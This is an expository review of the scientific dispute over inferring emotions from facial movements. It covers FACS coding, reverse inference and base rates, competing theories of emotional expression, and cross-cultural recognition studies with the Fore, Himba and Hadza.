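# Reading emotion from faces: the scientific dispute and what it means for AI that monitors distress

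## What does it mean to read an emotion from a face?

Reading emotion from a face means inferring what a person feels from the visible movements of their brows, eyes, cheeks and mouth. Psychologists have studied this systematically for almost a century. Engineers have tried to automate it as part of affective computing, the building of systems that detect, interpret or respond to human emotion. Some of these systems are built for distress detection, which means inferring automatically from a face, a voice or text that someone is suffering, in crisis or at risk of harm. How well any of this can work depends partly on how closely facial movements track what a person feels, which psychologists still dispute. Basic emotion theorists hold that some emotions have a characteristic expression that people in all cultures can recognise. Constructionists and others expect expressions to vary with the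 person, the situation and the culture.

Most people outside the field believe that each emotion has its own facial configuration, a pattern of movements such as a scowl or a smile, which appears regularly enough with that emotion, and rarely enough without it, to reveal it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review for people who use emotion research rather than produce it, calls this the common view. The review concentrates on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. According to the common view, people scowl in anger, smile in happiness, frown in sadness and gasp with wide eyes in fear.

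The common view has had practical consequences. Barrett and colleagues point to its influence on children's posters, emojis, the training of FBI agents and American airport security staff, a widely used test in autism research, and jurors who look for remorse in a defendant's face. Microsoft wrote in its description of its emotion software at the time that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

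The common view is to some degree a simplification that no careful scientist would endorse. Few researchers, if any, think that every instance of anger looks the same, and Barrett and colleagues quote two basic emotion theorists, Keltner and Cordaro, denying any one-to-one correspondence between facial movements and emotional experience. In the *Supplemental Material* to their review, Barrett and colleagues say that individual scientists need not hold the common view. They claim that most laypeople believe the science supports it. As a rough check, they asked 23 students and postdoctoral fellows to search the web for "emotional facial expressions". On all 21 result pages with pictures, the most prominent picture showed the six "basic" expressions.

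### Describing a face without interpreting it

Testing the common view requires a way to record facial movements without assuming what they mean. The standard tool is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978 and revised with a colleague in 2002. FACS breaks facial behaviour into action units, each a single visible movement that corresponds to the contraction of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 1 (AU1) is raising the inner corners of the eyebrows. AU4 is lowering the brows, the main movement in a scowl. AU12 is pulling up the corners of the lips. Together with AU6, raising the cheeks, it forms a Duchenne smile, which many people believe shows real happiness.

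A FACS coder writes "6 + 12" rather than "happy". Erika Rosenberg, who trains FACS coders, insists in *FACS Background* that coders note which units moved and that any interpretation comes afterwards. She even avoids the word "expression" because it suggests that something inside has become visible outside, and she thinks that most facial behaviour probably expresses no inner state. In a quicker variant, EMFACS, coders score only events that resemble combinations linked to emotion. According to *Facial Action Coding System*, a web page from the Paul Ekman Group, which sells the manual, a researcher still has to translate these codes into emotions.

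Matching facial movements to emotions depends on theory, and the published lists differ. Barrett and colleagues compare several. For anger, one gives a core pattern of action units (AUs) 4 and 7 (brows lowered, eyelids tightened). Another gives AU4, 5, 17, 23 and 24 (brows lowered, upper lids raised, chin raised, lips tightened and pressed). Only the lowered brow appears on both lists. The codes for fear and surprise also overlap heavily. One code for fear is AU1, 2 and 5, and the code for surprise adds a dropped jaw to those three.

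Coding one minute of behaviour with FACS takes an average of 100 minutes, according to Rosenberg, which explains the appeal of automating it. Expert coders' agreement on individual action units is good but imperfect, at about .80, so there is some error before anyone infers an emotion.

### Four different things to detect

"Emotion recognition" can refer to at least four kinds of claim, and each needs its own kind of test.

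| What the system detects | An example of the claim | What a test has to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A movement | The brows went down | A trained coder's FACS codes, or electrical signals from the muscle |
| A perceived emotion | People who see this face call it angry | The judgements of a group of observers |
| A felt emotion | This person is angry | The person's own state, usually known only by their report |
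| A clinical state or a risk | This person is depressed, or may come to harm | A clinical assessment, or what happens later |

Success at one of these does not carry over to the next, as the step from movement to perceived emotion shows. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett reproduces a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams's face moments after she had beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Seeing the rest of the photograph changes the emotion the viewer perceives in her face to triumph, although a perfect FACS coding of the face would be identical in both cases.

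The step from perceived to felt emotion has caused more trouble, because researchers blurred the two for decades. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, separate three questions that the literature has run together: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately observers judge what those people feel, and how observers respond to an expression regardless of the feeling behind it. They found that four sources of face photographs appear in two thirds of the face-perception studies that psychologists and neuroscientists published between 2000 and 2020. Nearly all of those photographs show people posing. For some sets, the photographers told people which muscles to move without naming an emotion. For disgust, this meant wrinkling the nose, parting the lips and pulling down the lower lip. A volunteer who labels such a picture "disgust" agrees with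 other volunteers, and possibly with the photographer, but learns nothing about the poser's feelings, because the poser had no relevant feelings. Scores from these experiments are often called accuracy, but they measure agreement. Likewise, software that learns from observers' labels at best learns to predict what observers would say.

Agreement still matters because people act on what they see. Dawel and colleagues compare this to judgments of trustworthiness. Observers are poor at telling from faces who is trustworthy, yet their impressions affect how they vote and how harshly courts sentence.

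Inferring a clinical state from a felt emotion is a further step. A person can be sad for an afternoon without being depressed, because depression is a pattern of symptoms over weeks. Risk of self-harm concerns what a person might do in the future. Even a device that measured sadness perfectly would need separate evidence, from clinical assessments or from following people over time, to show that it could detect depression or risk of self-harm.

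### From the face back to the feeling

Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy has made a reverse inference: reasoning from an observed sign back to an unseen state. In the notation of probability the quantity wanted is p(emotion | face), the probability of the emotion given the face. Experiments on what people do with their faces mostly estimate the opposite quantity, p(face | emotion), which is how often the face appears when the emotion is present. The two can lie very far apart, and Bayes's rule connects them:

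p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) ÷ p(scowl)

As an invented example, suppose a person is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 35% of angry moments, and scowls in 10% of all other moments because of concentration, bright sunlight or a bad joke. Out of 10,000 moments, 500 are angry, and 175 of those include a scowl. The other 9,500 include 950 scowls. Only 175 of the 1,125 scowls come with anger, so an observer who inferred anger from every scowl would be right about 16% of the time.

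In this example, the scowl roughly triples the probability of anger, from 5% to 16%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the action. A 16% chance of anger may be a good reason to ask a friend what is wrong, but it is far too low to justify pulling a traveller out of a queue.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of moments when the person is angry. If the same person were in a laboratory where they were angry half of the time, and the 35% and 10% rates stayed the same, the same scowl would mean anger 78% of the time. A detector that does well on a test set with equal numbers of angry and calm faces can therefore do badly in an office, where most people are calm.

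These conditional probabilities are easy to confuse. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, 16% in the example. A diagram in the review by Barrett and colleagues mislabels it as the probability that an angry person is scowling, which is the 35% figure.

### The four criteria

Barrett and colleagues hold that a reverse inference from face to emotion is justified only if the evidence strongly satisfies four criteria.

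In this dispute, reliability means how often the configuration appears when the emotion is present, which is the 35% above. Doctors call this the sensitivity of a test, while elsewhere in science reliability usually means the consistency of a measurement. Specificity is how often the configuration is absent when the emotion is absent, which is 90% in the example. Neither measure is useful alone. If a participant scowls throughout an experiment, reliability for anger will be 100%, but nobody could use the scowl to tell the angry moments from the others.

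Generalisability is whether the figures hold for other people, settings and cultures, including in ordinary life as well as the laboratory, and among people in small, remote communities as well as students in rich countries. Validity is whether the person was really in the emotional state the researchers assumed. Barrett and colleagues write that studies almost never address validity. If a facial configuration fails any of the four criteria, they want scientists to call it a scowl or a smile rather than an expression of anger or happiness.

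Barrett and colleagues set thresholds for the first two criteria, adapted from a 1999 paper by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Rates of 70% to 90% count as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate, 20% to 39% as weak, and anything lower as none. They treat correlations the same way, so a coefficient between .20 and .39 is weak evidence, meaning that people sometimes scowl in anger, but not most of the time. The invented 35% falls in the weak range, as do most averages from laboratory studies of the faces people actually make.

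These cutoffs are fairly loose conventions. They grew out of an argument about how often observers pick the expected word for a photograph. Barrett and colleagues filled in the middle band by interpolation and assumed that the same numbers would "presumably" suit studies of how people move their own faces. A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance, which is 50% with two emotions and two faces but about 2% when an observer has 51 configurations to tell apart.

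A bigger difficulty is that the four criteria omit the base rate of the emotion. Suppose the scowl's reliability rose from 35% to 90% for the person who is angry 5% of the time, while specificity stayed at 90%. Both figures would be in the strong band, but a scowl would still mean anger only 32% of the time. Strong scores on this scale can show that a face and an emotion are linked, but they don't justify inferring the emotion from the face when the emotion is rare.

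### No independent measure of emotion

All of these calculations require knowing when a participant was angry. To find out whether scowls reveal anger, a researcher needs another way to tell that a participant is angry, and that method must itself have been validated in the same way.

If anger had its own pattern of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating, researchers could check faces against it. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) looked for such patterns in 202 studies that had induced emotions in healthy adults and measured activity in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates those functions. About 59% of the measures rose on average across the emotions, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal within the same emotion, and the method of inducing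 it, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of the variation.

Barrett is also a senior author of this study, and the result fits her constructionist theory. Defenders of bodily signatures reply that pictures viewed in a laboratory may be too weak to trigger the full response, an objection Siegel and colleagues discuss. That may be true, but it does not help a researcher who needs a working measure now.

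Brain scans have not yielded a consistent marker for each emotion. Within a single study, computers can often distinguish emotions using patterns of brain activity, but Barrett and colleagues report that the patterns fail to replicate across studies. *More than labels* describes earlier work by its own research team in which most of the brain activity that predicted fear depended on what the person was afraid of, with different regions involved for heights and for spiders. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that current instruments may be too crude.

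So researchers fall back on human judgement. Most often they ask participants what they feel, though some people cannot put their feelings into words and others are unaware of them. They can also ask observers, but this measures perceived emotion, which may not be what the person feels. Or they can assume that an event such as an electric shock causes fear, though some participants may only be annoyed. Each method rests on its own reverse inference, and the studies measure how closely facial expressions match someone's judgement of the emotion.

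Better technology does not by itself remove the circularity. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* presents evidence that measured patterns in the face predict people's labels for specific emotions, beyond what the pleasantness and intensity of the feeling predict. Pleasantness and intensity explained more than 80% of the variance in participants' own ratings but only 13% of the variance in the classifier's output. This is evidence that faces carry finer information than some constructionists expect, but success was still judged against what the participants reported.

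Without a direct measure of emotion, studies can err in favour of either side. If people scowled every time they were angry but often misreported their anger, scowling would wrongly look unreliable as a sign of anger. Results can also be biased towards the common view, because experimenters usually choose the most typical trigger for each emotion, which should produce the most typical face. A low rate of the expected face under those conditions is harder to attribute to misreporting.

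## What do the rival theories of emotional expression say?

The theories disagree about why faces move. Suppose a doctor tells a man that his cancer has come back, and he smiles and thanks her for being so clear. None of the theorists would conclude that he is happy, but they would explain his smile in different ways and make different predictions about his face once he is alone.

In August 2015 the website Emotion Researcher published statements of three of the theories by their proponents. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro defended basic emotion theory, James Russell defended constructionism, and Alan Fridlund defended the behavioural ecology view, which treats facial displays as social signals of what a person is likely to do. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino then questioned all of them in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015).

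### Basic emotion theory from Darwin to Ekman

Basic emotion theorists trace their view to Charles Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), although Darwin did not think expressions had evolved to communicate. As Fridlund (2015) explains in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, Darwin thought some expressions were remnants of movements that had once been useful, some were the opposites of those movements, and the rest were an overflow of nervous excitement. A sneer, for instance, would be a remnant of an ancestor's bite. Darwin had reason to stress useless remnants because the anatomist Charles Bell had argued that people have certain facial muscles solely for expression and that these were evidence of God's design.

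The idea of a short list of emotions, each with its own facial expression, came later. *Inside-Out*, a critical history of the theory by Crivelli and Fridlund, credits the idea to the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who began publishing his theory in the 1960s. He proposed eight "primary affects" (interest, surprise, joy, anger, fear, distress, disgust and shame) and later added a ninth. He thought a trigger set off each affect automatically, whatever the person was thinking, and produced a distinctive facial configuration that people everywhere could recognise. Tomkins based the list on personal observation, especially of his own young child.

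Paul Ekman kept the idea of automatic programs, settled on six emotions and added a role for culture. In his theory, an emotion produces its characteristic facial expression unless the person follows a display rule. Display rules are learned habits of masking, muting or exaggerating an expression to suit the occasion, such as smiling at parties and lowering one's eyes at funerals. Because people control their faces imperfectly, traces of the hidden emotion can still show.

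Ekman's theory would treat the patient's smile as a mask, put on out of politeness over the expression that fear or sadness produces. A careful coder might see that the inner corners of his brows are raised but his cheeks are not. Raised cheeks are part of the Duchenne smile, which Ekman took as the sign of real enjoyment. When the doctor leaves, the patient's smile should fade and the expression underneath should show.

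The best-known evidence for display rules comes from a study in which American and Japanese participants watched a disgusting film. Their faces moved in similar ways when they watched alone but differed when they watched in company, and Ekman concluded that cultural rules had modified a biological expression. Russell objects in *Debate* that the researchers had not specified beforehand which rule the Japanese participants would follow or what face it required, and had no independent evidence that they were following one. The two groups may have felt or paid attention to different things in company.

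Russell accepts that people follow display rules, but he objects that if a theorist can invoke one whenever the expected face doesn't appear, no observation can count against the theory. Ekman made this problem worse in 1997 by conceding that people may follow display rules even when alone. As Fridlund points out, the people who were alone in the film study may then have been following rules too, so nobody can tell which faces in the study were the biological ones.

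### The current version: more emotions, and more than the face

Keltner, Cordaro, Alan Cowen and others have since changed the theory a good deal. They now describe an expression as a sequence that unfolds over time and may involve the voice, gaze, posture, head movements and touch, so they no longer expect a snapshot of the face to carry the whole signal. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, count 24 emotional states that people can communicate through at least one channel, and a later review, *Emotional Expression* (2019), puts the number at more than 20.

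Some of these states have no distinctive facial expression. People can convey gratitude by touching a stranger's arm, but not by a facial expression or a sound. Embarrassment, by contrast, is nearly impossible to convey by touch. Other states share a facial movement but differ in the rest of the body. A smile with the head back and the chest expanded signals pride, while a controlled smile with the head down and the eyes averted signals embarrassment. So these theorists would want to see the patient's eyes, head and posture as well as his mouth. If he looked down as he smiled, they might read the smile as embarrassment, which they think serves to appease others.

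The theory also allows for more variation than it used to. Keltner and Cordaro describe the links between emotions and behaviour as probabilistic, with a core that recurs across cultures and local "accents" shaped by display rules. Keltner and Monroy (2026), in *The expression of awe*, write that emotion categories have no defining essence and are families of related states. Awe at a kind act and awe at a thunderstorm, for example, may differ in how threatening they feel. Keltner and Monroy still expect an episode of emotion to come with a brief pattern of behaviour that other people recognise, that is somewhat similar across cultures, and that has parallels in other social mammals. For awe, the facial part of that pattern is raised brows, an open mouth and a slight smile. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from people imagining something awe-inspiring, such as a huge waterfall,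 and very little from people who were spontaneously awed.

Even the word "basic" is unsettled. In 2015 Keltner and Cordaro wanted to drop it because they could not see what a non-basic emotion would be. Keltner has since returned to it, arguing with Monroy that awe is a basic emotion.

### Constructionism: feelings, concepts and predictions

Russell's best-known idea is a map of feeling with two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* summarises this model, in which each emotion occupies a point or region on the map. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so people cannot tell them apart by these two dimensions alone. Constructionists think people distinguish them using concepts they have learned. Barrett and Lida write in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and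 Related Fields* that no modern constructionist they know of believes emotions are nothing more than mixtures of valence and arousal, though critics sometimes interpret constructionism that way.

Russell also wants to break emotions into their parts. In his example, Sally meets a bear and judges it to be dangerous. Her heart races, she looks for an escape route, she feels afraid, and at some point her eyes widen and her brows rise. If "fear" is the name for this whole package, then saying that fear caused her expression means that the package caused one of its own parts. It is more useful to ask which of the other parts moved her face. Russell guesses that it was the search for an escape route. He cites an experiment in which people watching a horror film reported fear but had nothing to escape from, and rarely made the expected face. If he is right, calm people who are searching for something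 will also widen their eyes, so wide eyes would have low specificity as well as low reliability as a sign of fear.

Lisa Feldman Barrett's version, the theory of constructed emotion, describes how the brain deals with ambiguous sensations. A pounding heart may come from fear, climbing stairs or coffee, and the brain senses the pounding but not its cause. It therefore makes predictions by reassembling pieces of past experience that resemble the present situation. These predictions include both a plan for what the body should do next and a forecast of the sensations that will follow. In this theory, preparing to act gives rise to the feeling, whereas most other theories hold that the feeling leads to the action.

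The brain builds a concept on the spot to suit the situation, grouping past experiences that served a similar goal, such as removing an obstacle or avoiding harm, even though they may have little in common physically. Barrett and Lida compare this to how people classify a dandelion, which is food in a salad, a weed in a garden and a flower in a bouquet. Incoming sensations then confirm some of the brain's predictions and correct others, and the pattern that fits best becomes what the person does and feels. If the brain has drawn on past episodes of anger, the result is a new instance of anger.

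On this account, facial movements are part of the plan for action. An angry person may scowl and shout, but may also cry, freeze, laugh, or smile to intimidate. The patient's smile can be part of this instance of fear rather than a way of hiding it, because smiling has helped him through difficult conversations before. His fear may look quite different at home, and both faces would be equally genuine.

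Barrett and Lida think that people learn emotion concepts mainly from their culture, with words as an important aid. This learning can be fast. In experiments they cite, children learned new ways to categorise facial movements after as little as 12 minutes.

### Types or populations?

Barrett calls basic emotion theory typological. In this theory, anger is a type with a prototype, or best example. The prototype is similar enough to other instances of anger, and different enough from the prototypes of other emotions, to identify new cases. Real episodes vary around the prototype, and the theory explains much of this variation as the result of display rules or mixed feelings.

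Barrett prefers to think of anger as a population of varied instances, an idea she takes from Darwin's account of species. The average member of a population need not exist. Barrett and Lida note that the average American household had 2.53 people in 2020, though no actual household did. In the same way, the scowling face of anger is only a summary, and may be a stereotype. Expressions of anger vary with the situation and the person's goals. One person may have many kinds of anger, and someone from another background may have different ones, so researchers have to discover the patterns rather than decide on them in advance.

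In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett asks how much the typological view can accommodate before it fails, which is a fair question now that its defenders describe emotions as families without essences. Her own theory, constructionism, faces a similar question. Barrett and Lida hold that the existing evidence, including findings that support the typological view, is consistent with constructionism, and that most published studies cannot test constructionism rigorously. Constructionists therefore need to specify which results their theory rules out. The clearest candidate would be a facial configuration that accompanied one emotion, and only that emotion, across many situations and cultures.

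### The behavioural ecology view: faces as social tools

Fridlund began as a basic emotion theorist and wrote papers with Ekman. He changed his mind mainly because of research on animal signals. Biologists had come to see these signals as behaviour that serves the signaller's interests rather than as readouts of an inner state, while recipients learn how far to trust them. Fridlund applies the same reasoning to people. A smile invites friendly contact or play, a "sad" face recruits help, an "angry" face warns someone off, and a "disgusted" face signals rejection. None of these requires a particular feeling, since a person can want company when happy or when miserable. Fridlund uses "intent" to mean where the interaction is heading, which the person may not be aware of.

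Scarantino asked Fridlund why evolution would favour announcing one's intentions, since this seems to give useful information to rivals. Fridlund answered that a face is a move in a negotiation. A threatening face signals that an attack may follow unless the other person backs down, and this often takes less effort and is safer than attacking at once.

The two theories are hard to tell apart using the most common kind of experiment, in which people match photographs of faces to emotion words. In a 1999 study that Fridlund cites, participants matched the standard faces to descriptions such as "back off or I'll attack" as successfully as to words such as "anger". So high agreement on the emotion words does not show that the faces express emotions.

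People also make faces when nobody is there, and Ekman and two colleagues argued in 1990 that this contradicted the social view. Fridlund replied that people who are alone are often interacting with someone in their imagination, as when they rehearse an interview, grieve for someone they want back, or tell themselves off. He and his colleagues found that solitary smiling depended on the audience even when the audience was only implied, as when participants sat alone but believed that a friend was taking part elsewhere. Other researchers have replicated the effect. This is good evidence that an imagined audience can affect solitary expressions, but it does not show that every solitary expression has one. Since Fridlund also counts people as their own audience, it is hard to think of a solitary expression that he could not explain.

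In Fridlund's view, the patient may smile to reassure the doctor, keep the conversation short or ask her to be gentle. He might smile the same way alone in his car while working out how to tell his wife. If the smile wavers, Fridlund would see a conflict between intentions, perhaps between wanting comfort and wanting to leave, rather than a leak of true feeling. An observer would learn more about what the smile meant by watching what he and the doctor did next.

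### Appraisal theories

Appraisal theorists look at how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is new, threatening, or in the way of a goal. In the versions that Klaus Scherer and others developed, specific appraisals produce specific facial movements, so an expression forms piece by piece. Judging news to be unexpected might raise the brows, and judging it to be an obstacle might lower them. The patient's smile could then come from one appraisal among several, such as relief that the waiting is over.

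In other versions of appraisal theory, appraisals describe how someone experiences a situation but do not cause the emotion. Barrett accepts appraisals in this descriptive sense. She and Lida classify the causal theories as typological and note that most research on them has looked for a single pattern that identifies each emotion, although some recent studies model the variation.

### What each theory predicts, and where they agree

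| Theory | The faces people make | What observers perceive | Differences between cultures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic emotion theory | A core pattern for each emotion, with variation around it | The emotion, at rates above chance, and more reliably with voice and body | A shared core with local accents |
| Constructionism | Many faces for one emotion, and one face for many emotions | A meaning that observers construct from context and learned concepts | As large as the differences in situations and concepts |
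| Behavioural ecology view | Faces that change with the audience and the aim of the interaction | What the person is likely to do next | Either similarity or difference, since evolution and learning can both produce each |
| Appraisal theories | Separate movements that follow separate appraisals | How the person evaluates the event | Differences where people evaluate events differently |

Cross-cultural experiments can show how widely people share a reading of a face, but not by themselves why they share it, so they are a weaker test of these theories than they may seem. People everywhere might make the same face because they inherited it, or because they all learned it from similar experiences. Fridlund makes this argument in *Debate*, and Keltner and Cordaro concede that the two explanations will be hard to separate using data on expressions. Russell proposes "minimal universality", in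 which people everywhere use faces, along with whatever else they know, to work out what is going on with someone, but may not sort what they find into the same categories.

The camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Russell, like Keltner and Cordaro, rejects any one-to-one link between emotions and facial movements. Fridlund does not believe in such a link either, though he would not answer Scarantino's question as worded because he thinks "emotion" has no workable scientific definition. Keltner and Cordaro also accept that correlations between the predicted movements and people's reports of their feelings tend to range from .25 to .40, and Barrett and colleagues would class most of that range as weak. Keltner and Cordaro attribute the size of these correlations partly to method, since people report their feelings after the fact and laboratory experiments rarely provoke strong fear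 or anger.

Scarantino suggested that happiness might still cause smiling the way smoking causes cancer, by making it more likely. Russell was willing to consider this but regarded it as an intermediate step. Researchers would still have to identify which part of happiness causes smiling and under what conditions, much as they had to identify the carcinogens in smoke.

All the camps also agree that faces carry social information. Keltner and Cordaro credit Fridlund with drawing attention to the relationship between the person making a face and the person seeing it, and they now treat intentions as part of what an expression signals. Like Fridlund and Russell, they want researchers to study real interactions. On evolution, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) argue in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* that basic emotion theorists and Barrett largely agree that emotions help people respond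 well to specific situations. They argue that basic emotion theorists mostly ask how emotions evolved, while Barrett mostly asks what causes them in the moment.

The two sides still dispute how much of an expression's meaning stays the same when the context changes. Keltner and Cordaro grant that context strongly affects how people read a face, but they call it a "safe bet" that the effect will shrink when observers can also hear the voice and see the body. Barrett expects no combination of signals to have a fixed emotional meaning. When Keltner and Cordaro wrote this in 2015, few if any studies had tested whether people recognise emotions more reliably from several kinds of signal than from one.

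## Do people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces?

In the 1960s, Paul Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, separately asked people in Western and Eastern countries to match emotion words to photographs of faces. Silvan Tomkins was advising both men but, according to Ekman (1993), told neither about the other, so their results were independent. Both found high agreement. People in all these countries might still have learned these expressions from the same films and magazines, so Ekman looked for people who had seen very little of either.

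### The Fore studies

In 1969, Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Wallace Friesen published their first results from the Fore, who live in the highlands of New Guinea. They tested some Fore in Pidgin and others in their own language, and also tested the Sadong of Borneo. Participants matched photographs of posed faces to six emotion categories. The table gives the percentage who chose the expected emotion, as reproduced in *Chapter 3* of an online psychology textbook from Penn State.

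| Expected emotion | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore (in Pidgin) | Fore (in Fore) | Sadong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 | 44 | Most chose other emotions |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 | 56 | 52 |

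Guessing would give about 17% agreement, and nearly every figure is well above that. Agreement on happiness was high everywhere. For fear, disgust, surprise and sadness, the Fore and the Sadong agreed much less than the other groups did. Between 25% and 31% of the Fore called the fearful faces angry.

A list of words is awkward to use with people who cannot read, so for a second study, published in 1971, Ekman and Friesen told Fore participants a short story and asked them to pick the matching face. In the sadness story, a man's child has died and he feels very sad. In the fear story, a man sits alone in his house in an empty village, with no knife, axe or bow, while a wild pig stands in the doorway and will not leave.

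Adults chose from three photographs, so guessing would give 33%. They picked the expected face 86% to 100% of the time for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger, 69% to 87% for sadness, 77% to 89% for disgust and 65% to 71% for surprise. For fear, they picked it 64% to 87% of the time when neither of the other photographs showed surprise, but only 28% to 52% of the time when one did. Penn State marks none of the three fear results that included a surprised face as statistically significant.

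Children scored between 76% and 100%, which the textbook treats as further support for an evolved ability. But they chose from two photographs, so they would have scored 50% by guessing. In the fear story, they never had to choose between a fearful face and a surprised one, which the adults had failed to tell apart. The adults' test of disgust was also easier because their disgust stories never came with an angry face, although 23% to 30% of the Fore in the first study had called disgusted faces angry.

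There are also doubts about how the researchers ran the early studies. Barrett and colleagues could not tell from the published record whether Ekman's circle tested five remote groups or eight between 1969 and 1975. They also cite Sorenson's later account that when participants described a face in other terms, such as "she is just looking" or "he is stupid", the researchers asked them for a feeling word. Until 2008, the claim that people everywhere recognise the six emotions rested largely on three papers about four remote groups.

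### Agreement in larger samples

Far more evidence comes from literate societies. In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined the results of 87 experiments on more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. By the thresholds that Barrett and colleagues use, observers' answers agreed strongly with the expected emotion when the person in the photograph came from their own culture, and moderately when the person came from another.

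Psychologists call this difference the in-group advantage. One explanation is that expressions have local accents, meaning that the same expression varies slightly between cultures. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), a systematic review, gives the example of smiling, which may signal happiness everywhere even though cultures differ in whether people usually smile with the mouth open or closed. Current basic emotion theory allows for such accents, so the in-group advantage is not strong evidence against it. But a single figure for how often people agree on the emotion in a face may still be too high for some observers and too low for others.

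About 95% of the 87 experiments used posed faces, and all but four asked participants to choose from a set of answers. Most did not report how often people applied the word "angry" to faces other than a scowl, so they provide little evidence about specificity. The very large sample does not fix these problems, because most of the experiments share them.

### How a list of words raises agreement

In 1994 James Russell argued that the standard method had produced much of the agreement. Schiano, Ehrlich and colleagues (2000) summarise his objections. Many studies used the same black-and-white photographs of a few highly trained actors. Participants often judged a whole series of faces, which let them compare one with another. Russell objected most to forced choice, in which participants have to pick from a short list of emotion words.

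Asking people to choose from a list of emotions can raise agreement without changing what they see in a face. Suppose 100 people see a scowl and say the first word that comes to mind, and 45 say "angry", 20 "frustrated", 15 "puzzled", 10 "determined" and 10 "disgusted". If they must instead choose from happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted and surprised, the 30 who saw frustration or determination will probably pick "angry" as the nearest word. If 5 of the puzzled people do the same, agreement rises from 45% to 80%.

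Participants can also work by elimination. Someone who doesn't know what a frightened face looks like can still match it to the pig story if the other two faces are clearly angry and disgusted. Partial elimination also helps. In *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues give the example of a participant who can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated. That leaves "afraid", "angry" and "disgusted" from the same list of six, so a guess will be right a third of the time. A researcher who assumes that chance is one in six would conclude that people recognise the specific emotion.

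Basic emotion theorists replied that if forced choice produces the agreement, letting people reject every word should reduce it. In *The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions*, Frank and Stennett added the option "none of these terms are correct". Agreement on the expected words stayed above chance, and participants used the new option for an unfamiliar expression. Adding four more emotion words did not change this pattern. This is good evidence that the word list alone does not create the agreement, although Frank and Stennett accept that the original format may have been prone to false agreement.

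Another answer is to drop the list of emotion words and let people use their own. Ekman pointed out that when Izard did this, people across cultures still agreed on most emotions. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) cite similar results from free responses and from matching faces to stories. Barrett and colleagues read the free-response evidence less favourably, saying that in cities it shows moderate agreement for posed faces and weak agreement for spontaneous ones. These two summaries are closer than they sound, because even moderate agreement is far above chance when someone guessing from a whole vocabulary would almost never choose the expected word. Scores also depend on whether the researcher counts "frustrated" as a kind of anger.

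In a newer method called reverse correlation, participants label thousands of random movements on a computer-generated head, and researchers work out which movements lead each person to see a given emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe a study by Rachael Jack and others that used this method with British and Chinese participants. The researchers found 62 distinct patterns, which they could summarise as four. One resembled the standard happy face, another resembled the surprised face, a third combined fear with anger, and the fourth combined disgust with anger. Participants still chose their labels from a list, but the result suggests that the two cultures may share broader categories than six separate emotions.

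### Sorting and naming in small societies

Matsumoto and Ekman wrote in 2004 that researchers now appeared to agree that some emotions have universal expressions, and mainly disagreed about how many. Experiments over the following decade reopened the question of whether any do. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, including Barrett, compared Americans with the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia.

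Each participant received 36 photographs of six African American people posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The other half first heard words for the six categories, and the researchers repeated the words during the sorting.

Without the words, the Himba tended to group smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but they mixed up scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When the researchers asked what was in each pile, the Himba mostly named actions, such as laughing or looking at something, while the Americans mostly named emotions. When both groups heard the words, the American piles came close to the six expected categories, but only the smiling and wide-eyed piles stood out clearly among the Himba. Even these two piles may reflect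 something simpler than emotion recognition, because the smiling faces were the only pleasant ones and the wide-eyed, fearful faces were the most agitated.

Gendron and colleagues conclude that emotion words help create the pattern that earlier researchers had called universal, but one of their measures supports this only weakly. They calculated the percentage of faces from each category that ended up in a pile where that category dominated. Across both cultures, the score was 54% without emotion words and 59% with them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the cultures was clearer, at 50% for the Himba and 67% for the Americans.

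The American results also show a weakness of free sorting. Without the emotion words, the Americans put pouting and nose-wrinkling faces in the same group, but that is not good evidence that they cannot tell sadness from disgust.

Gendron later led a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania whose way of life may resemble the one in which universal expressions are supposed to have evolved. Barrett and colleagues report that the Hadza could match faces to stories when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Those who had been to school or spoke Swahili did better than the others. Of the 27 with the least outside contact, only 12 reliably chose the wide-eyed, gasping face for the fear story.

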